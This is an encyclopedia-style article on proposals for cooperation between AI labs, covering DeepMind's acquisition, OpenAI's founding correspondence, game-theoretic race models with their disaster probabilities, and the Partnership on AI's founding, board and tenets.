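# Cooperation Mechanisms Between AI Labs, from the Partnership on AI to the 2026 Slowdown Proposals

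## Why AI development looked like a contest among a few labs

A cooperation mechanism between AI labs is an arrangement meant to make rival developers of advanced AI act together on safety, or to weaken their reasons to race. A lab here is an organisation, or a division of one, that develops advanced AI systems. Between about 2014 and 2020, people who worried about where such systems were heading proposed several of these mechanisms: a shared forum, joint principles, a promise to stop competing with a rival and help it instead, and a promise to share extremely large profits. Proposals for labs to slow down together came later.

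Most of the early proposals were based on the assumption that only a few labs, known to one another, could be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Although AI research was by then a large international discipline, this small-field assumption grew out of the events of roughly 2014 to 2018 and a fairly small circle of people in California and London.

### What the labs expected to build

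The people in that circle did not all mean the same thing by AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) defined it as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, so an AI could be general in this sense without being very good at anything. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) gives Deep Blue as an example of the contrasting category, narrow AI. The program beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do almost nothing else.

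OpenAI, a lab founded in San Francisco in 2015, defined AGI by performance. Its leaders circulated a draft charter in April 2018 that described AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable creative work. The published charter dropped the word "creative". Under the published definition, a system with broad abilities counts as AGI only if it does most paid work better than people do, so whoever controls it controls something close to a substitute for the workforce.

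That alone would make it worth a great deal to be first. Many writers on the subject expected more. Fitzgerald and colleagues summarise a scenario in which a "seed" AI improves its own design, the improved version does the same, and the process ends in a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. If the process is quick, a lab with a small early lead could end up with one that nobody can close. Some researchers disagreed, holding that AI would never outsmart humanity or that the prospect was too remote to merit attention. But labs could compete to be first without being sure that superintelligence was achievable.

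This led to worries about a race. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe the race as a collective action problem, in which the labs as a group are better off if they all keep a high standard of safety, but each lab can improve its own chance of winning by skimping on it.

People who worried about AGI in these years feared both haste and the wrong people winning. A lab that fears haste should want fewer competitors, or an agreement among them, but a lab that fears the wrong winner has a reason to enter the race.

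### Google buys DeepMind

DeepMind, the London company that did much to start this contest, began in 2010 with three founders, including Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023), they believed their understanding of the risks of AI put them in a unique position to protect the world. They also needed money. Hassabis first showed the company's name in public on a slide at the Singularity Summit, a conference funded by the investor Peter Thiel. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article by Hal Hodson, describes the lecture as a pretext for getting a minute alone with Thiel.

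Thiel invested in DeepMind. About two years later Hassabis met Elon Musk at a conference organised by Thiel's fund, which had also invested in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Over lunch at the SpaceX factory, Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Time magazine's *The control key* (2023) recounts that Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way of monitoring it. A few weeks after the conversation, Musk described the company to Larry Page, Google's co-founder.

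Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for an undisclosed price. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (AFP, 2014) cited estimates of $400 million to $500 million, while Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, put the price above $500 million. Efrati also reported, citing two people familiar with the deal, that Google had agreed to the unusual condition of setting up an ethics board to make sure nobody abused the technology. A LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* names Suleyman as the DeepMind leader keenest to press Google for such a board.

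Hassabis described the board as an early precaution. In an interview quoted by 9to5Google, he said that his researchers were still playing Atari games but were "on the first rungs". Little is known about what the board did. Guardian journalists repeatedly asked who sat on it and whether it had met, and for years they got only one answer on the record. In January 2016, at the press conference about DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, Hassabis told them that the company had convened the board and that it was "progressing very well", but he did not name its members. The board therefore existed in some form within two years of the sale, but outsiders could not tell whether it had any power over Google.

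### OpenAI as a counterweight

Some people who had watched DeepMind grow thought the sale had put the company most likely to win the race inside one of the world's richest companies. Their reaction is unusually well documented because Musk later sued OpenAI, and the court case and OpenAI's replies made the founders' emails public. A LessWrong user collected them in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The opposing sides chose which emails to publish, and the selection reflects their dispute. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's founders used one batch to argue that Musk had not always opposed corporate influence, and OpenAI maintains that he left after failing to get majority equity and full control. The emails are weak evidence about who was right, but fairly good evidence about how the founders saw the field, since the two sides weren't arguing about that.

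On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that might attract many of the "top ~50" researchers, with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. His plan a month later was to start with a group of seven to ten people. Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide together how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious.

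That committee was never formed, but the plan for it is a clear example of the assumption that the field was small, since it counted only fifty researchers as important and left five trustees to act for everyone else.

By November Greg Brockman, another founder, was drafting the public announcement. He hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group, "looking to collaborate widely", and would shift the conversation towards humanity winning instead of any one company. Musk replied that the lab must announce a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. By 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined. The next day OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000 and asked for a personal promise to ignore rival bids.

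Although the message was collaboration, Musk saw DeepMind as the enemy. He wrote in February 2016 that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress", that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and that its chance of building a true general intelligence would probably pass 10% within two or three years. The correspondence does not include Hassabis's view, so it cannot show whether Musk's suspicion was fair.

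Some of OpenAI's founders soon had the same suspicion about Musk. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", but objected that the proposed structure would allow Musk to become a dictator himself if he chose. This is a serious problem for the idea of a counterweight, because adding a better-intentioned lab helps only if it stays better-intentioned, and it puts one more competitor in the race either way.

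### Why so few organisations seemed to count

The first shortage the founders noticed was of researchers. Sutskever argued in February 2016 that AGI was out of reach because key ideas were missing, that top people produce such ideas, and that large computing clusters helped but mattered less. Google's purchase of DeepMind had already set off what Fortune (2019) called an expensive race for specialists. In notes on pay, also from February 2016, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was offering new recruits a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. One candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock, and one of OpenAI's own researchers had turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook. Brockman also named the two best scientists OpenAI lacked, one at Google Brain, Google's other AI group, and one at DeepMind.

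Within eighteen months the founders were at least as worried about computing power. Sutskever explained why in June 2017. The owner of a big cluster could once run many experiments at the same time, but could not make any single experiment much larger or faster, so a university group could still compete with Google. Then several teams learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of processors. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a lab needed to stay competitive grew ten- to a hundredfold.

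In July he estimated the gap in computing power. He credited Google Brain with around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips on which researchers train neural networks, and Facebook's lab with 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. The figures for rivals deserve some caution, because they were guesses in a memo requesting money, in which he also predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. Andrej Karpathy, who was advising Musk, reached a similar view from public accounts. He wrote in January 2018 that DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, and that Alphabet, Google's parent, could easily pay this out of a net income of some $20 billion. He concluded that OpenAI's funding model could not reach the scale it needed to compete. By the end of that year Musk was telling the others that they needed "billions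 per year immediately".

This shift from talent to money changed who could enter the field. A shortage of researchers keeps a field small, and its members tend to know one another. Expensive computing keeps out universities and startups, but any large company or government can pay for it. Karpathy pointed out in the same email that others could re-implement a published advance almost immediately. A newcomer with enough capital could therefore cross the barrier that looked highest in 2018, and the founders partly recognized this. When Musk read in July 2017 that Beijing wanted to lead in AI by 2030, he wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed.

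Personal ties made the field feel even smaller. The people involved could email one another directly, and they often held grievances. Thiel had backed DeepMind and was a part-time partner at Altman's Y Combinator. Musk had invested in DeepMind before he helped found its rival, OpenAI. Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, had come from Google.

### Dozens of projects, four of them large

Researchers who counted AGI projects found many more than a few. In 2017, Baum searched academic papers, conference proceedings and the web for active projects trying to build AGI and found 45, in 30 countries. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72, in 37 countries.

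The count rose from 45 to 72 mostly because the team searched more thoroughly for the second survey. They added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code, and concluded in hindsight that at least 70 projects had already been active in 2017. They consider even the later figure a lower bound because they relied on public information and searched mainly in English.

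| Size (approximate full-time staff) | 2017, as first found | 2017, with hindsight | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (5 or fewer) | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Small-medium (5 to 15) | 12 | 21 | 23 |
| Medium (15 to 30) | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| Medium-large (30 to 50) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large (50 or more) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A much wider search added 25 projects to the count for 2017, none with more than about 30 people. Across the whole field, the smallest projects were one person's hobby, while the largest had over a hundred times as many staff. The field therefore had few large projects but many in total. On the face of it, the table supports the founders, because the small projects hardly matter if staff and money decide who gets to AGI first.

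The four large projects are not quite the ones that the founders were watching, though. They include DeepMind and OpenAI, but the other two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were academic efforts in Lausanne to simulate the brain, and the published emails show no anxiety about either. Google Brain, which Sutskever thought had the most hardware, is not among the 72 because Fitzgerald and colleagues judged that it focused on narrow AI. They left out groups working on deep learning (the method behind most recent progress) unless a group said that it was trying to build AGI, explaining that such groups would otherwise have swamped the results. The surveys were therefore based on declared intentions, whereas the founders were judging capacity. A company with the people and the chips but no stated interest in AGI was left out, even though it could become a contender by deciding to pursue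 AGI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank that Baum directs, made a similar point in its summary of the 2017 survey, noting that all six projects based in China were small but that some were part of large organisations that could expand them quickly.

Baum nevertheless saw a good deal of room for cooperation on safety, because all the larger projects were in the United States or allied countries, many projects shared staff or parent organisations, and most claimed to be working for humanity or for knowledge. The obstacle was that few had begun working on safety. Even in 2020, the survey team could identify only 18 of the 72 projects as active in it.

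The small-field assumption appealed to anyone who wanted to change this, because persuading the top of the field might take only a weekend, while persuading 72 projects in 37 countries would take a treaty or a regulator. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, held a private meeting at the Asilomar Hotel in California, the guests included Hassabis, Musk and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI lab, according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018). Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to spread the fear of AGI, also attended. The organisers could ask these people directly to agree to a text. When OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, it likewise assumed that it would know which project that was and whom to contact.

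## Why fewer competitors were expected to make cooperation easier

A small field made meetings easier to arrange, and some theorists thought it would also change how labs behaved. They reasoned that a lab with fewer rivals has less reason to cut corners and needs to trust fewer others before it can risk being careful. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published a mathematical version of the claim about corner-cutting in October 2013, three months before Google bought DeepMind. The argument about trust comes from a 2019 paper by three OpenAI researchers, who worked it out for two labs and left larger fields to later research.

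### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

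μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety altogether. That point is decisive if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, but rarely worth the danger if they range from 0 to 10.

A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. The paper calls e "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. OpenAI's founders described something close to an enmity of 1 when they wrote to one another about an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis.

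Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. (They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.) If a team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, as opposed to watching a rival win, is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected cost is ε/n, because the extra risk of disaster matters only if the team wins, and it wins one time in n. Gain and cost balance at

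s = μ / (en),

and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en.

The number of teams matters because it affects how likely a team is to face the consequences of its own recklessness. A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so it seldom faces them, and each added team makes the others less likely to face theirs. No team gains from the recklessness, because in equilibrium the most capable team wins, just as it would have if every team had taken full precautions.

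The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

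These percentages are useful for showing the direction of each effect, but they are worthless as forecasts because nobody can measure μ or e. More teams and more enmity both increase the danger, and at this value of μ, so does more information.

Extra teams make the race safer in one case, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough. The weak teams are then the ones that gamble, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. At a μ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues treated this as a special case. They suggested reducing the number of teams by encouraging groups to merge, and reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. OpenAI's 2018 stop-and-assist clause, a promise to help a careful rival, would on paper have helped somewhat to reduce both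 the number of teams and the enmity between them.

### How much trust cooperation takes

The 2013 paper mentions agreements between teams only in passing. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield asked when a lab would find it rational to keep such an agreement.

Like AI labs, drug companies gain from getting to market early, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. According to the paper, the most likely explanation is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. These pressures are weaker in AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is, many of the harms fall on third parties, and in 2019 there was little regulation aimed at AI. Competition can then push every lab below the safety standard that the labs themselves would prefer. This argument assumes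 that being first is fairly valuable, which the paper concedes may be false, because later entrants often do better by learning from the pioneer.

In the paper's terms, a lab cooperates if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, and defects if it lets that investment slip. Cooperating labs can go on competing over research and products. For one lab facing one rival, the payoffs are:

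| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab cooperates** | a | b |
| **Lab defects** | c | d |

If the lab believes that its rival will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is rational when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab gets 10 if it and its rival both cooperate, −4 if only the lab cooperates, 8 if only the rival cooperates, and 0 if neither does. If the lab believes its rival will cooperate with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p − 4(1 − p) from cooperating and 8p from defecting, so cooperating is the better choice if p is above 2/3.

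Each term in the inequality corresponds to one of five factors that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield say favour cooperation. In the example, changing any one of the payoffs by two points lowers the required trust to 50%.

| Factor | What it means | Change in the example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The lab is more confident that its rival will cooperate | p rises | 67%, but the lab is likelier to have it |
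| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | a from 10 to 12 | 50% |
| Low exposure | Being let down costs less | b from −4 to −2 | 50% |
| Low advantage | Taking advantage of a careful rival is worth less | c from 8 to 6 | 50% |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse | d from 0 to −2 | 50% |

The factors affect one another. A lab that has more to gain from cooperating is easier to trust, and a lab that shows trust tends to receive it, so trust or distrust between labs can build on itself. Repeated dealings also help, because a lab that cheats can expect the others to retaliate later. Askell and colleagues add in a note that very rapid progress would weaken this protection by making the race more like a one-off game.

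In this example, the lab prefers mutual caution (10) to getting away with a betrayal (8), so it would cooperate if it were sure enough that the other lab would too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If the reward for betrayal rises from 8 to 12, the inequality requires p to exceed 2, which is impossible, so no amount of trust makes cooperation the better choice. The labs are then in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, disputes this second model and invites readers to enter their own probability of doom. The result depends heavily on that probability, because a lab that expects a reckless victory to end in catastrophe has little to gain from betrayal.

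### Adding more rivals

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield did not extend their inequality to a larger group of developers, but they listed the number of developers among the things that future research should vary. A simple example shows why it might matter. If the payoffs stay the same, the rivals decide independently, and a single defector spoils the outcome for everyone, then the lab must be 67% sure that all of its rivals will cooperate.

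| Rivals | Trust needed in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 9 | 96% |

For the 72 projects in the 2020 survey, each lab would have to be more than 99% sure that each of the other 71 would cooperate. No lab could be that confident in 71 strangers, but it might be 82% confident in two rivals whose founders it knows, which is why a smaller field was expected to make cooperation easier.

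Both assumptions are questionable. A hobbyist who ignores the agreement does not undermine it, so only labs capable of winning should count. Rivals also do not decide independently. If one lab defects, others may follow, and if the leading labs all sign publicly, a holdout may feel pressure to join. The calculations therefore probably underestimate the chance of cooperation among many competitors, but they explain why people who reasoned this way cared so much about which labs were in the lead.

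Economists have since built more elaborate models of the AI race, and those that vary the number of labs mostly support the older view. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

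The same model partly supports the idea on which Altman and Musk founded OpenAI. A publicly supported project designed to put safety ahead of speed can improve the outcome even though it adds a competitor, partly because private firms respond by becoming more cautious. As with OpenAI, that depends on the newcomer staying committed to safety.

Gan (2026) quantified the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model of the "takeoff period" between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. One lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving early makes a lab more likely to win it.

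| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In this model, a lab slows down only if another month of delay reduces the danger enough, and the reduction it requires grows with the number of labs. When there are two labs, each accepts a month's delay if it cuts the cumulative hazard by 5.0 percentage points. The threshold rises to 8.3 points with three labs and 10.6 with four. One reason, as in 2013, is that a lab in a bigger field bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. The other is that it has more rivals to take the prize from.

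Gan set the row for three racing labs largely by assumption, taking the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusting the strength of the contest until three labs chose to spend half their computing power on research. The comparison between rows is more informative, but it assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case calculated, from one lab to five.

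In Gan's model, having fewer labs reduces the risk much less than a binding agreement does. Going from four labs to two cuts the chance of catastrophe from 81% to 53%, while a rule that binds every lab cuts it to 6%. Restraint by a single lab is also much less effective than a common rule. If one of three labs slows to the pace of that rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they devote to research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. On this evidence, the main benefit of having few labs would be that they can reach a binding agreement more easily, but the model does not cover how labs reach one.

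In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that competition can produce a race to the bottom when there is an advantage to moving first, but can also make firms wait too long, because each hopes to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense.

### Few labs, but close together

Fewness was never enough by itself, even in the 2013 model. When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over the runner-up, Δ, and on enmity:

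s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

If two teams with an enmity of 1 are only 0.1 apart, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. With five such teams and a lead of 0.8, the chance is 20%. The number of teams matters here only because adding teams reduces the average lead, which is μ/(n + 1) for n teams.

Askell and colleagues reached the same conclusion through their five factors. When front-runners are close, a small betrayal may be enough to take the lead, so each side has more to gain from betraying the other and more reason to expect betrayal. They cited OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause as one way a lab might try to avoid a close finish.

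That counts against the assumption that a small field makes cooperation easier. The features that kept the field small, such as the price of computing power and a few dozen sought-after researchers moving between employers, also tended to keep the leading labs level with each other. The ease of copying that Karpathy had pointed out had the same effect. A field of two or three labs with similar budgets, hiring from the same pool, is close to the worst case in the 2013 model.

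A large lead may not make every team more cautious either. In the model, a team that knows it is well behind has no reason to take risks to catch up, but people may behave differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a race game in which players who fell behind turned to unsafe development, and in which a rival's behaviour also mattered. The finding is only suggestive, because the race was short and artificial, each player's risks fell only on that player, and the result came from exploratory analysis. The finding is consistent, though, with how OpenAI's founders wrote when they believed DeepMind was far ahead.

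Several recent models include only two competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes a symmetric race between two players, with the United States and China in mind, but acknowledges that the real race may have more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a front-runner and a laggard, each choosing between racing and a moratorium, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to prefer the moratorium. Because these models fix the number of competitors at two, they can show whether two is few enough for cooperation but cannot test whether having fewer competitors makes it easier.

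In the most detailed of these models, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the outcome depends on the danger. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill (0) to full speed (1). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

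The outcome depends on what the paper calls the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to race from the safety threshold. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a slow pace together, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. If it is above (1 − g)α, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Between those values, the firms would rather both pace, but each will race if it expects the other to, so either outcome is possible. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, this middle region runs from 0.5 to 1.

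So two profit-seeking firms can restrain each other without a government if both face enough danger and know it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had called this common danger "shared downside". A disagreement about how dangerous AI is can therefore prevent cooperation between two labs as completely as having many competitors can.

### What labs should know about one another

*Racing to the Precipice* found, most surprisingly, that risk was lowest when no team knew anyone's capability, including its own. A leader who knows that a rival is close is tempted to cut corners, so the paper suggested that teams might sometimes do better to keep what they knew secret. But openness can be safer than partial secrecy. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of only 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both know everything. The paper also warned that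 secrecy makes trust harder to build.

The OpenAI researchers, by contrast, proposed four strategies in 2019, at least three of which would tell labs more about one another. One was to open more of AI development to outside scrutiny, for example by explaining publication decisions, admitting visitors to the lab or paying people to find faults. They wanted labs to do this in stages, so that neither side had much to gain by cheating at any one step. The others were to correct false beliefs, such as the belief that labs' interests conflict more than they do; to work together on shared problems, including safety research and data sets, within the limits of antitrust law; and to reward high safety standards, perhaps with early access to the newest computing hardware.

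Later work has qualified the 2013 result. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) pointed out that the earlier model assumed the team with the highest score always wins. In their own model, a better performance only improves the odds, and public knowledge has two opposing effects. Some rivals discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are level and drastically reduce safety. Public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than each side knowing only its own when a small lead is nearly decisive, and safer otherwise. Their historical example is the atomic bomb, where the United States put speed before safety partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress.

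Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, so they can use news about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, and each can respond if the other breaks away. In one version of their model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, as happens when labs keep their best models in-house for months. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks away build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, and at moderate levels of danger the firms cannot sustain a slow pace if the delay exceeds a certain length. On this account, transparency helps labs protect an arrangement they already have, but labs without one may learn only that they are closely matched.

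Gan examined the extreme case, in which every lab immediately publishes every capability finding. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's work adds to a danger that it bears in full, so the labs slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Real publication falls well short of this because labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals also read what they publish.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes a lab that has found a dangerous capability and can publish the evidence. Publishing helps others defend themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the lab is ahead, and the rival may speed up in response. Labs with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. Paying labs to report produces more warnings but makes each one more likely to speed up a rival. Voluntary warnings still reduce the overall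 risk if a lab's only reward for publishing is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, because the lab would have stayed silent if the rival's response had looked worse than the accident.

Ding's real-world example is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Public records do not show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence that labs respond to rumours of progress. OpenAI said it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing that someone outside the company had made a breakthrough.

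### Lessons from nuclear power and chemicals

Askell and colleagues compared how two other industries in the United States tried to solve this kind of problem themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, inspects plants and helps their operators share good practice. Responsible Care is a self-regulation programme in the chemicals industry. Observers generally consider the nuclear institute more successful.

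The paper says that a regulator "may" account for the difference between the two programs, an explanation that does not depend on the number of companies. Under an arrangement with the nuclear institute, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal body that oversees American reactors, can check the institute's work and back it with penalties. Responsible Care has no such backing. In terms of the five factors, a penalty makes defection less rewarding, and a company that knows its rivals face the same penalty has more reason to trust them. Two cases are too few to establish that the regulator made the difference.

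In 2019, AI labs had no regulator comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so any forum or set of principles they created would have started out more like the chemicals programme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but found little evidence of how well such measures work in the long run.

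## The Partnership on AI, a forum founded by five companies in 2016

On 28 September 2016, at the headquarters of IBM's Watson division in New York, researchers from Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, usually called the Partnership on AI. DeepMind took part under its own name, although Google owned it. The partnership soon had a staff and a budget, and in 2026 it reached its tenth year.

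### How the founders set it up

According to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016), the first conversations were between researchers at the five companies, who had been talking for about a year and began to discuss a nonprofit early in 2016.

Fear of regulation gave their employers a further reason to agree. Earlier in September, *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, a New York Times article on the talks, reported that one of the industry's main concerns was that regulators would write rules for AI. The companies were therefore trying to design an organisation through which they could police themselves, although they had not worked out how. Their model was the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and campaign groups work on free expression and privacy.

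The founders at least partly wanted to agree on ethical standards before a government imposed some, whereas the theorists had wanted rivals to trust each other for the sake of safety.

In its founding announcement, the Partnership on AI promised equal numbers of corporate and outside directors. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, described a board of ten, with one seat for each company and five for people from universities and nonprofits. The companies sent senior researchers, including Yann LeCun of Facebook and Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning. Conn (2016), in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*, identified the first co-chairs as Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind founder who had pressed Google for an ethics board.

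The board soon grew to twelve. Apple had taken part in the talks since before the launch and became a member in January 2017, Vanian (2017) reported in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*. Business Insider's *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI* listed six outside directors who joined at about the same time, including Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the economist Jason Furman, and Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. The tax data in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* list Amodei as a director for 2017 but not for any later year.

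Under the rules in the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, Google and DeepMind share one board seat and take turns filling it. Directors approve the general strategy but do not decide what a project concludes, which is supposed to stop a founding company from suppressing a finding that would cost it money. The founding companies funded the first years with grants. Every for-profit partner also makes an annual charitable contribution, and the Partnership does not let companies tie their main funding to particular projects.

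### What members agreed to do

The Partnership on AI's *Tenets* list eight principles that members say they "believe in and endeavor to uphold". Most are broad aims, such as benefiting as many people as possible, listening to the public and making AI systems understandable. Under the sixth, which is the most specific, members will work to protect privacy, keep AI robust and "within secure constraints", and oppose uses that would violate human rights or international conventions. The eighth comes closest to a promise of cooperation, since members will strive for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and openness among AI scientists and engineers". It concerns how researchers treat one another and does not cover what their employers build or how fast.

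In Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016), Horvitz said he had the sense that lawyers at some of the other companies were checking what the draft's wording might mean for business. But he did not think anyone regarded the final text as a compromise. Good drafting may be one reason, but this would also be expected because the text required no company to give anything up.

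Participation in the Partnership's work was optional. Terah Lyons, its first executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in April 2018 that partners chose which working groups to join, and that one person from a company and one from a nonprofit led each group (*Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, 2018). She said partners would contribute to the organisation's conclusions but "never individually dictate" them.

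The tenets and published governance rules do not require members to follow recommendations, tell other members what they are developing, or admit inspectors, and there is no penalty for ignoring the tenets. The founders had a stricter example in their own model, the Global Network Initiative, which has outside assessors review how its member companies apply its principles. A lab in the Partnership could race as hard as it liked and remain a member in good standing. In terms of the five factors that Askell and colleagues later listed, the forum might raise trust between labs, but it did not change the rewards for cutting corners.

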